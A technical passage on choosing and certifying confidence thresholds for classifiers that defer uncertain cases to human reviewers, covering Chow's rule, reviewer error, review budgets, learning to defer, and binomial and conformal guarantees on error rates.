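Chow's paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate alone. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94 moves 40 cases in every 1,000 from rejected to accepted. Those cases have an error probability of about 5.5%, so they add about 2.2 errors. Adding up the errors from each step over the whole range gives the error rate without any labelled cases, but only if the probabilities are exact.

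Real reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer errs on 3% of the cases and those errors also cost €100 each, a review costs 5 + 0.03 × 100 = €8 on average. The condition becomes (1 − p) × 100 ≤ 8, and the threshold falls to 0.92. For a reviewer with error rate e, the rule is

p ≥ 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ − e

The threshold falls because handing over a case achieves less.

All of this depends on p being accurate near the threshold. Suppose the cases scored 0.95 are really right only 90% of the time. The deployer expects each acceptance to cost €5 on average, but it costs €10. If a perfect reviewer is available for €5, accepting these cases instead of sending them to review loses the deployer an average of €5 per case, or €5,000 on 1,000 cases, with 100 errors instead of the expected 50. With the reviewer who errs on 3% of cases, the average loss is €2 per case. Miscalibration far from the threshold costs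 nothing here, because a case with a true probability of 0.99 is accepted whether its score is 0.97 or 0.999.

### Whole-system errors

Selective risk excludes the cases that people decide. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier makes 14 errors on the 700 photographs it accepts, a selective risk of 2%. If reviewers err on 10% of the 300 rejected photographs, they add 30 errors, so the whole system gets 44 of 1,000 wrong, or 4.4%, compared with 8% for the machine alone. The next table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds.

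| Threshold | Errors accepted | Photographs reviewed | Reviewer errors | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 0 | 8.0% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 100 | 10 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 14 | 300 | 30 | 4.4% |
| 0.98 | 4 | 500 | 50 | 5.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 cuts the selective risk from 2% to 0.8%, but it also sends 200 more photographs to the reviewers. They get 20 of these wrong, while the classifier got 10 wrong. The whole system therefore makes 10 more errors, and a deployer who watches only the selective risk would miss the increase.

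The table uses the same reviewer error rate for every group of photographs. Reviewers may well do better on the extra 200, which are easier, so the deployer needs to measure reviewer error rates on the cases the system rejects. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) states the general condition that reviewing a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often on that group than the classifier is. The classifier is right 78% of the time on the 300 photographs below 0.9, so even a mediocre reviewer helps there. On the 200 between 0.9 and 0.98, it is right 95% of the time, so reviewers must be right more often than that to raise accuracy.

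The same comparison can be made in money. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention…* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates a break-even review cost by dividing the error costs that review saves by the number of reviews. At a threshold of 0.9, review removes 66 errors and adds 30, leaving 36 fewer errors overall. At €100 per error, 300 reviews save €3,600, so review breaks even at €12 per photograph. With perfect reviewers, the break-even cost would be €22. Because the break-even cost is an average over all the reviews, it doesn't show whether the last few are worthwhile.

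### A threshold for each class

One kind of error is often worse than another. If the inspection system classifies a cracked part as sound, the part may fail in use, whereas the factory loses only the part if a sound one is classified as cracked. The confidence threshold for accepting "sound" should therefore be higher than the threshold for accepting "cracked".

Yu and colleagues studied a case of this kind at The Dalles, on the Columbia River in the north-western United States, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. A classifier uses weather and river measurements to decide whether each day is too warm. In the study's main scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, Chow's comparison gives a separate threshold for each answer:

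- If the classifier says "safe", an error would be a miss. Review is cheaper when the chance of error exceeds 1/100, so "safe" must have a probability of at least 0.99.
- If it says "too warm", an error would be a false alarm. Review is cheaper when the chance of error exceeds 1/3, so a probability of 0.667 is enough.

Unequal costs also affect decisions made without review. Singh and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the classifier should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a warm day exceeds the false-alarm cost divided by the sum of the two error costs. Here that threshold is 3/103, or about 3%, instead of the usual 50%.

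Yu and colleagues tested several policies on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. The classifier was right on 92.7% of those days. One policy applied Chow's rule to the classifier's own probability. Another used a second model to estimate the risk of error from six groups of signals, including disagreement among several models and distance from the training data. The first row of the table is calculated from the percentage saving the researchers report.

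| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, alarm above 50% | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.0 |
| Classifier alone, alarm level adjusted for the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Second model estimates the risk of error | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |

Most of the saving came from adjusting the alarm level, which requires no reviewers. A deployer with very unequal error costs should make that change first, then judge a reject option by how much more it saves.

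The second model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did. It had a 0.889 chance of ranking a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, compared with 0.869 for the classifier's confidence. Yet the second model cost more to use. To call an answer "safe", it had to distinguish risks just below 1% from risks just above 1%, and it had learned from 1,195 days with an error rate of 8.2%, or about 98 errors, which is very little evidence about such small risks. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, the second model cost less than Chow's rule for six of them. A simple recalibration of the classifier's confidence, done separately for each answer, also beat Chow's rule for six, so the second model's extra signals seem to have added little.

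The costs in this study are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. When a miss cost 5 units instead of 100, the policy based on the second model cost 0.275 a day, slightly more than the 0.268 for the classifier alone. The reviewers were simulated, and when Yu and colleagues set the reviewers' accuracy at 90%, review lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. At 95%, review raised it to 93.6%. The break-even point predicted from the condition about reviewers and classifiers was 93.05%. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, taking their errors into account when choosing cases for review cut the cost from 1.994 to 1.563 a day, still far more than the 0.596 for the adjusted classifier without reviewers.

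#### Separate thresholds without known costs

A second argument for setting a separate threshold for each class applies even when all errors are equally serious. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out that a classifier can be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, so that no single threshold rejects the right cases. A higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second can correct this.

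They tried the idea on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland in England, which two classifiers sorted into five types, such as carrots and bare soil. At reject rates up to 20%, five thresholds gave higher accuracy than one. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used for testing. Five thresholds can always do at least as well as one on the data used to choose them, because setting all five to the same value gives Chow's rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much five thresholds would improve accuracy on new images. Where enough labelled cases exist, calibrating each class separately deals with the same problem, and the threshold can still be read as a cost ratio.

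Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, base the thresholds on workload instead. The deployer limits the share of positive cases that the system may reject and, separately, the share of negative ones. The method then searches for the two thresholds that work best within those limits. In a clinic, separate limits could prevent the system from rejecting nearly all the ill patients and hardly any of the healthy ones, which a single overall limit could allow.

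Each additional threshold must be set using labelled cases of its own class. The 14 accepted errors in the inspection test are few even for setting one threshold, and if only two of them are missed cracks, they provide little evidence for setting a separate threshold for "sound". The next section deals with this sampling error.

### Spending a limited review budget

When operators cannot review every case that Chow's rule would send them, the order of review matters. If all errors cost the same and reviewers are equally good at every case, the operator should start with the lowest confidence. With unequal costs, the right order is by expected saving:

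saving = chance of error × cost of that error − cost of review

The cost of review includes the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. We can compare two parts from the inspection system using the river study's costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a perfect review. The classifier calls the first part sound and gives that answer a probability of 0.95, so a review saves 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4 units on average. It calls the second part cracked with a probability of 0.6, so a review saves 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 units. An operator who starts with the least confident answer would pick the second part, although reviewing the first saves 20 times as much.

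Yu and colleagues prove that taking cases in this order, and stopping when the saving reaches zero, gives the lowest cost for any number of reviews. Each additional review saves no more than the one before it. On the river data, though, the best way to estimate the risk depended on the review rate. Chow's confidence did best when the system sent 15–20% of days to review, and other scores did better at lower and higher rates.

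#### How much a budget buys

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Murić and Minton (2026) simulated how performance varies with budget for yes-or-no decisions. Their system answers "no" below a lower threshold and "yes" above an upper one, and sends everything in between to a person. They drew 10,000 probabilities from each of three invented distributions, tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each simulation 100 times.

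In the balanced distribution, most probabilities were near 0 or 1. With up to 20% of cases going to review, the best pair of thresholds gave an F1 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.93. F1 without review, calculated from the same distribution, would have been about 0.88. Further review raised F1 by progressively smaller amounts. When the simulated classifier gave mostly low probabilities, reaching the same F1 took considerably more review.

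These figures are a best case, because the simulation assumes perfectly calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers. The simulation is useful for planning, because a deployer can replace the invented distribution with its own scores, simulate reviewers who make errors at the measured rate, and estimate what another operator would achieve.

The best position for the review band depends on the goal. Accuracy is highest when the operator reviews the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5. For the best F1, the band may have to be lower and can be lopsided. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, consider scores that aren't probabilities, such as the blood level of the protein PSA, used to test for prostate cancer. They show that the best band at a fixed coverage is centred on the score at which cancer is as likely as not, provided the risk changes symmetrically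 on either side. Real scores often lack this symmetry, so the researchers estimate both the centre and the width of the band from data.

#### Errors that a reviewer can fix

So far the saving has depended on the chance and the cost of an error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add a third factor, which is how easily a reviewer can put the error right. They rank cases by

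review value = chance of error × ease of repair × seriousness / cost of review

Their test used 720 answers, of the kind a language model might write, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had put a known type of error into each of the others, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. The review budget was 20% of the answers, or 144.

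Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, at least 60% had to go unreviewed, so both rankings found about as many wrong answers as the budget allowed. However, the reviews could repair only about 43 wrong answers when ranked by risk, compared with about 102 when ranked by review value. This left 88.1% and 71.6% of the wrong answers uncorrected, respectively.

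The second ranking did better largely because the errors it selected were easy to repair. It selected nearly all the changed numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the table, but in a detailed run it selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. When errors were weighted by seriousness, it left more error unreviewed than the simple risk ranking did. No people took part in this test either. The researchers assigned an ease of repair to each type of error and used fixed rules to decide which answers counted as repaired. Withholding a wrong answer without repairing it earned no credit, although in many workflows that would prevent the harm.

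Reviewing a rejected photograph saves little if it is too blurred for the reviewer to judge, however likely the classifier is to be wrong. A new photograph would help more. The formula for expected saving therefore needs the reviewer's error rate on that kind of case rather than an average over all cases.

### Classifiers trained together with a rejector

The methods described so far add a threshold to a finished classifier. In learning to defer, developers train the classifier together with a rejector, a second function that decides which cases go to a person, using records of that person's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) illustrates the benefit with an example in which the cases fall into two groups and the expert is good at the larger one. A classifier trained alone concentrates on the larger group, because most of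 its errors are there, but one trained with the rejector can leave that group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

Some rejectors choose among several experts. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), the rejector outputs 0 to leave a case to the classifier, or an expert's number to send it to that expert. As the title indicates, the method also accounts for unequal costs and for how many cases each expert can handle.

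The joint design's scores are harder to interpret. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) examines the number that Mozannar and Sontag's method produces for the option of deferring. When the classifier is useless on a case and the expert is always right, this number is 0.5, although one would expect it to be close to 1. The system still defers correctly, because 0.5 is higher than the number for any class. But an operator or certifier who reads it as the probability that the expert is right would think the expert is right only half the time. The paper proposes a different training method to make the number usable as that probability.

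Joint training also ties the classifier to particular people. If it has specialised in cracks because the present operators are good at scratches, its weakness on scratches becomes dangerous when those operators leave. The developers may then have to collect the new operators' decisions and train again, whereas a deployer with a separate threshold can update it by entering the new operators' error rate in the formula. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) names two related risks: relying too much on imperfect experts, and unclear accountability when a model and a person share decisions.

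A middle option is to keep the classifier fixed and add only the rule for deferring. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows that the optimal rule is then to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount. This is Chow's rule with an imperfect reviewer, except that the reviewer's error rate can vary from case to case. Yu and colleagues adapted two learning-to-defer methods in this way for the river data. The methods cost 1.048 and 1.310 a day, more than reviewing every day. Because the classifier was fixed and the expert decisions were simulated, the result is little evidence about full joint training, but it suggests trying a calibrated score with a plain threshold first.

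### Control over the setting

A threshold is easy to change, and the review queue is a constant reason to lower it. The effect on the backlog is visible the same day, but the extra errors may take weeks to surface, and people may never trace them back to the change.

Waiting times rise much faster than workload. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a standard formula in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. Suppose the operators can review 375 photographs a day. With 300 rejected photographs, ρ is 0.8 and the factor is 4. With 356, which is less than a fifth more, the factor is about 19, so the average wait is nearly five times as long. A deployer who bases the threshold on review capacity should therefore leave some of it unused.

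Bartolucci and Vivo also modelled how an efficient team would review an AI system's drafts. The team checks a draft only if its risk of error is high enough to justify delaying all the other work. When risky drafts became more common, the risk needed to trigger a check rose from 0.106 to 0.329, which means the confidence threshold fell from about 0.89 to 0.67. This happened even though the number of drafts arriving had not changed and the team was using only 62% of its capacity, up from 50%. These values depend on invented costs, and nobody observed real reviewers, but they show that checks can become laxer when more drafts need them, without anyone being careless.

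Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar result for an automatic threshold that responds to the length of the queue. To minimize the total cost of errors and delays, the system accepts riskier cases as the backlog grows. They therefore add a safety limit, a level of risk above which the system may never decide alone, however long the queue is. The limit creates a minimum workload for people. If the inspection system must reject 300 photographs a day to stay within the limit and the operators can review only 280, the backlog grows by 20 a day, and no threshold can both respect the limit and stop that growth. The deployer has to add staff, take in less work or openly accept a higher error rate.

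*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, likewise holds that the rule for escalating cases must depend on the number of operators. It also requires the system to treat an action as denied if no operator can review it while it is still reversible. On the production line, this would mean holding back unreviewed parts when the queue is full.

The deployer should therefore set a minimum threshold before the system goes into service, while there is no backlog. Lowering the threshold within that limit should require approval from someone who is responsible for the error rate and isn't judged on the length of the queue. A shift supervisor can reasonably be allowed to raise it immediately, for example when a camera looks faulty. The increase should expire after a set time, because a higher threshold can also make the whole system worse, as raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 did with reviewers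 who err on 10% of cases.

For every change to the threshold, the log should record the old and new values, the time, the person who made the change, the reason, the backlog at the time, and the coverage and selective risk that the latest test predicts for the new value. For every case, it should record the score, the threshold in force, the classifier version and who or what made the decision. Having scores for both accepted and rejected cases lets the deployer work out how many reviews any other threshold would have caused. A certifier can also use the log to check whether the threshold tended to be lowered on busy days.

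The effective threshold can change even when the number stays the same, as it did when the second version of the inspection model squared its scores. Retraining, recalibrating or adding a class can also raise or lower it. Each of these changes should go through the same approval and log as a change to the threshold itself, and the old number should be tested again on labelled cases before it is reused.

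## Proving the error rate of accepted decisions

In the inspection test used to choose the threshold of 0.9, 14 of the 700 accepted photographs were classified wrongly. This 2% error rate is probably too low as a forecast for new photographs, because the deployer compared several thresholds on the same 1,000 photographs and kept one whose error rate looked acceptable. A threshold can look acceptable because the score separates right answers from wrong ones well, or because few errors happened to fall above it in this sample. Choosing a threshold by its error rate in the sample favors both kinds, but an error rate that was low by chance will probably be higher on new photographs.

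Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often this shortcut fails in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. In each simulated trial, they used 200 labelled cases to find the threshold that accepted the most cases with a measured error rate of at most 5%, then tested that threshold on 5,000 new cases. The error rate on the new cases exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. The shortcut also failed on real scores from systems that detect faulty machines by sound (20–68% of trials) and systems that detect AI-generated images (34–52%).

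### An upper limit on the error rate

Chance affects the test result even when the deployer fixes the threshold in advance. The next table shows how often a test of 700 accepted photographs would find 14 or fewer errors at several true error rates.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 700 | Chance of 14 errors or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 57% |
| 2.5% | 17.5 | 24% |
| 3% | 21 | 7% |
| 3.1% | about 22 | 5% |

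A true rate of 2.5% is quite compatible with the result, while a rate above 3.1% would produce so few errors less than one time in 20. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 3.1%. In general, for x errors among n accepted cases, the limit is the value b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ˣ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of x errors or fewer when the true rate is b. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and δ is the permitted chance of setting the limit too low, here 0.05. Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson limit. The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x) calculates the limit, which is 0.031 for 14 errors in 700 cases.

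The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many deployers ran such tests on their own systems, at least 95% of them would get a limit at or above their system's true error rate.

A certifier needs the upper limit because the measured error rate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One error in 50 accepted cases, 14 in 700 and 140 in 7,000 are all rates of 2%, but their upper limits are about 9.1%, 3.1% and 2.3%. A deployer who has to prove a rate below 2% with 700 accepted cases can have at most 7 errors, a measured rate of 1%, so the threshold has to be stricter than one that only brings the measured rate below 2%.

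### Choosing, freezing and testing

The simplest valid procedure uses two sets of labelled cases.

1. On the first set, choose a threshold that leaves a margin below the required error rate.
2. Write down the threshold, the classifier version, the required limit, the confidence level and the size of the test, and then leave them alone.
3. Run the frozen system once on the second set, which must have played no part in training, calibration or the choice of threshold.
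4. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate the upper limit.
5. Put the system into service only if the upper limit is below the required rate.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies this procedure to computer checks of mathematical answers. Its proof depends on keeping the two sets strictly separate. Because only one threshold is tested on the second set, the binomial limit needs no correction for the search for a threshold.

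If the two sets contain photographs of the same part, the second set partly repeats the first, even if no one looks at the wrong file. Similar cases within the second set cause a different problem. The binomial formula treats every case as independent, but 700 photographs of 70 parts contain less information than photographs of 700 parts, so the formula gives a limit on the error rate that is too low.

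Retesting a system until it passes brings the selection problem back. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one test. With five fresh test sets, its chance of passing at least once can rise to about 23%. If a deployer adjusts the threshold after a failure and reuses the same second set, that set becomes another selection set.

### Two tests from 2026

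Snowflake followed most of this procedure when it tested its own decision model, which sorted complaints to a US consumer finance agency into seven categories, such as mortgages and credit cards. Before comparing cut-offs on 300 complaints, Snowflake required at least 100 accepted answers and a measured error rate of at most 5%. The cut-off that met both requirements and accepted the most answers was about 0.906. It accepted 131 answers, of which 6 (4.58%) were wrong.

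That result could not have supported a claim of "below 5%", because 6 errors in 131 give an upper limit of about 8.8% even without a correction for the search. The tester therefore froze the cut-off and ran it once on 3,000 later complaints, a sample size chosen in advance. For comparison, the table includes a cut-off of 0.8 that was not derived from data.

| Cut-off | Accepted of 3,000 | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
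|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,340 | 158 | 6.75% | 7.67% |
| 0.906 | 1,524 | 55 | 3.61% | 4.50% |

The chosen cut-off passed, and the arbitrary one would have failed by a wide margin. To keep the sets separate, the tester had removed more than 375,000 repeated complaints from the archive and another 513 near-copies from the sample.

The error rate was lower in the test than during selection, although selection usually makes the earlier figure look too low. The drop may be due to chance or to a change in the mix of complaints. Credit reporting made up 33% of an earlier sample of 300 and 61% of the test. The 4.50% error rate applies to the test's mix and is weak evidence of the rate at a bank that receives mostly mortgage complaints. It also measures disagreement with the agency's recorded categories, which nobody had checked independently.

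*RobustDefect-LLM* tested a surface-defect classifier that accepted only 33 of 270 images and classified all 33 correctly. The paper fixed the threshold of 0.90 before the test, so the result is valid, but it is weak evidence. The exact 95% interval it reports for accuracy runs from 89.43% to 100%, so the error rate could be more than 10%. The one-sided upper limit on the error rate, as used for the inspection system, would be about 8.7%. Proving an error rate below 2% takes 149 accepted images with no errors, which means testing about 1,200 images at 12% coverage.

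The same data show why a threshold needs to be tested on images that weren't used to choose it. Both of the classifier's errors had scores below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have accepted 256 images without an error, for an apparent upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate. But anyone choosing 0.60 now would be doing so because the test showed where the errors were. The threshold is promising, and it would have to be confirmed on new images.

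### Proving very low error rates

When a test of n accepted cases finds no errors, the binomial formula for the 95% upper confidence bound b on the error rate reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. For small b, proving the bound takes about 3/b accepted cases. Each error found raises that number.

| Error rate to prove, with 95% confidence | Accepted cases needed with no errors | With 1 error | With 5 errors |
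|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10.5 million |

These are accepted cases only. At 70% coverage, 3,000 accepted photographs require about 4,300 photographs in the test.

A deployer who relies on the no-error column also risks failing a good classifier. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. At a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Planning a larger test that allows a few errors gives a good classifier a better chance of passing.

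A direct test of a 1-in-a-million target is usually impractical. If the production line accepts 700 parts a day, collecting three million takes almost 12 years. The classifier, the camera and the parts would have to stay the same throughout, because the result applies only to the system and conditions tested. The labels would also have to be nearly perfect. If the experts who supply them make one mistake in 1,000 parts, the test would record about 3,000 disagreements even for a flawless classifier.

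A deployer with a very strict target therefore needs more than a test of the classifier. One option is a second check, such as a pressure test of each part. Two checks that each miss 1 defective part in 1,000 together miss 1 in a million if their mistakes are independent, but independence is also hard to prove. If the second check misses half of the defects that the first one misses, the two together miss 1 in 2,000. Claims of extremely low error rates depend on such engineering arguments as well as on the classifier's test results.

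### Searching for a threshold with a guarantee

Choosing the threshold on one set and proving its error rate on another takes many labelled cases. The deployer can instead do both on one set, using a stricter upper limit to account for comparing several thresholds. Suppose it compares four thresholds and calculates each upper limit with 98.75% confidence instead of 95%. Each limit then has at most a 1.25% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the four is too low is at most 5%, and the deployer can choose any of the thresholds. For 14 errors in 700 accepted cases, the higher confidence level changes the upper limit as follows.

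| Thresholds covered | Confidence for each | Upper limit for 14 errors in 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 4.9% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tests only a small number of thresholds. The user supplies a trained classifier, a target error rate and the permitted chance of failure, δ. The algorithm then follows these steps:

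1. It sorts the m labelled cases by confidence score and takes the score of the middle case as the first threshold.
2. It counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates the binomial upper limit, using δ/k instead of δ. Here k is the number of steps, log₂ m rounded up.
3. If the limit is below the target, it moves halfway towards the lowest threshold still in play, to accept more cases. Otherwise it moves halfway towards the highest.
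4. After k steps, it reports the last threshold and that threshold's upper limit.

With 1,000 labelled cases, the search takes 10 steps. Each step's upper limit on the error rate has at most a δ/10 chance of being too low, so according to the accompanying theorem, all 10 limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The method assumes that the labelled and future cases come independently from the same population, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the score. If the score ranks cases poorly, the final limit can be far from the target, so the deployer needs to check the reported limit as well as the threshold.

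The proof is only a sketch, and it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one using earlier results from the same labels. Zhou and Wang's stricter correction removes this doubt by dividing δ among all the thresholds the search could have reached. For the inspection system, that would raise the limit from 3.8% to 4.9%. A certifier could instead ask for a fresh test of the final threshold.

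Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.001, a failure chance of 1 in 1,000. On CIFAR-10, they searched for a threshold on about 5,000 images and checked the result on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 79% of the new images and misclassified 0.92% of those it accepted. On CIFAR-100, with a 2% target, it accepted only 21%. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses, and the better of two networks met a 2% target while accepting 59% of images. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

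Guaranteeing an error rate from few labelled cases can leave almost nothing to automate. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, the classifier was wrong on 10% of all cases and the allowed error rate was 5%. With 200 labelled cases and the full correction, the exact binomial limit accepted less than 1% of cases on average. The uncorrected shortcut accepted 85% but exceeded the allowed error rate in 49% of trials. Even if none of the accepted cases is wrong, proving a 5% error rate in this setting takes 149 accepted cases with the exact limit and 1,520 with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but looser formula.

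A limit on errors also doesn't limit the reviewers' workload, since a system that rejects every case meets it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), on the use of AI in safety-critical engineering, notes that earlier methods maximize or report coverage without guaranteeing it together with the error rate, and proposes requiring both guarantees. For the inspection system, the deployer could split the 5% chance of failure equally between the two claims. If the system again accepts 700 of 1,000 photographs in a fresh test, with 14 errors among them, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that selective risk is below about 3.3% and coverage is above about 67%.

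### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. It returns a set of plausible classes for each case, and the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method works with any classifier.

Suppose the deployer has 999 labelled photographs that the classifier didn't see in training. For each one, a program calculates 1 minus the softmax share of the true class, so a high value means that the true class got a small share. The program takes the 950th smallest of these values, say 0.70. For a new photograph, it lists every class for which 1 minus the share is at most 0.70, that is, every class with a share of at least 0.30. The doubtful part, with shares of 0.59 for sound, 0.36 for scratched and 0.05 for cracked, gets the set "sound or scratched". The clear part, with a share of 0.94 for sound, gets only "sound".

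The guarantee requires the labelled photographs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new photograph's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. A distribution shift, such as parts from a new supplier, breaks both this assumption and the one behind the binomial limits.

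#### Why an average over all cases is not enough

If a reject option accepts a part whenever its set contains just one class, more than 5% of the accepted decisions can be wrong, because the 95% applies to all photographs together. Out of 1,000 sets, about 50 will miss the true class, and most of those are likely to be small, because a set that lists two of the three classes leaves out only one. If 700 sets contain one class and all 50 misses are among them, 7.1% of the accepted decisions are wrong. If only 200 sets contain one class, the figure could be 25%.

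Results on real data can be worse. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug candidates in which the sets were supposed to miss the truth only 1% of the time. More than 30% of the sets that contained only "active" were wrong, and "active" is the result that would make a candidate worth pursuing.

Jin and Ren restore the guarantee for selected cases by comparing each one only with the labelled cases that the same rule would have selected in its place. With a fixed confidence threshold, this amounts to calibrating the sets on accepted cases alone. Each comparison then uses less data, and some accepted parts may get a set with two classes.

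#### Controlling a loss

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed classes to other losses. A deployer could count a loss of 1 whenever the machine accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With n labelled cases, the rule chooses the lowest threshold at which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that the cases are exchangeable and the loss never increases as the threshold rises (Angelopoulos, 2026, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*). In the inspection example, 14 accepted errors in 1,000 photographs give 15/1,001, or 1.5%.

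This 1.5% is a share of all photographs, including those sent to the operator. A much worse system that accepts only 100 photographs and gets 14 wrong would also score 1.5%, although 14% of its accepted decisions are wrong. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that the error rate among accepted cases (selective risk) is harder to control because the number of accepted cases also varies by chance. Selective risk can also rise with the threshold. If a slightly higher threshold rejects 10 more photographs, all of which the classifier had right, selective risk goes up from 14 in 700 to 14 in 690.

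Angelopoulos extends the guarantee to selective risk by adding a correction for how much the chosen threshold depends on any single labelled case. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy among the accepted images was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. However, the correction was estimated by resampling the data, a step that has no proof yet. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) and *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) also propose methods aimed at accepted cases.

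Angelopoulos's corrected guarantee is still an average over the labelled sets a deployer might have drawn, so one deployer's error rate can exceed the limit if another's stays below it. Learn then Test, a third method in the same test, guaranteed with 90% probability that the deployer's own threshold would meet the target, and it accepted fewer images as a result. A certifier judging a particular system needs this kind of guarantee, which the binomial limit also gives.

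#### What no test can promise about one case

The upper limit of 3.1% applies to accepted parts as a group, so an operator can't use it to determine how likely the machine is to be wrong about the part on the screen. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for an individual case are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

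A deployer can still prove an upper limit on the error rate for a smaller group that it names in advance. The 200 inspection photographs with scores between 0.9 and 0.98 contained 10 errors. If a fresh test gave the same result for that group, its upper limit would be about 8.3%, far above the 3.1% for all accepted photographs. Dividing the cases further leaves fewer in each group and loosens the limit, and a group of one case has no useful limit.

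### Testing reviewers as part of the system

All the limits so far ignore what happens to the rejected cases. The READY framework, from *READY or Not*, tests the whole arrangement of machine and reviewers. Its measure is the share of all cases that end with the right result:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the coverage, a is the machine's accuracy on accepted cases, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the cases they receive. READY uses the same choose, freeze and test procedure and qualifies the system only if the 95% lower limit for R on the second set reaches the target.

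When reviewers decide the rejected test cases, the calculation is the same as before. Suppose the inspection test is repeated with fresh photographs, and the machine again makes 14 errors on 700 while reviewers make 30 on the other 300. The whole system gets 44 of 1,000 wrong, or 4.4%, with an upper limit of about 5.6%. A certificate that gives only the machine's upper limit of 3.1% would leave out the reviewers' 30 errors, which are most of the total.

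The framework's case study covers 16 AI agents that answered audit questions about hospital patients, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold and another 375 to test it, with a target of 76%. They chose thresholds that beat the target by 5 percentage points on the first set. In the test, 15 agents qualified. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% but failed because its lower limit was 72.5%. Over a range of targets, 95% of the agents qualified with the 5-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

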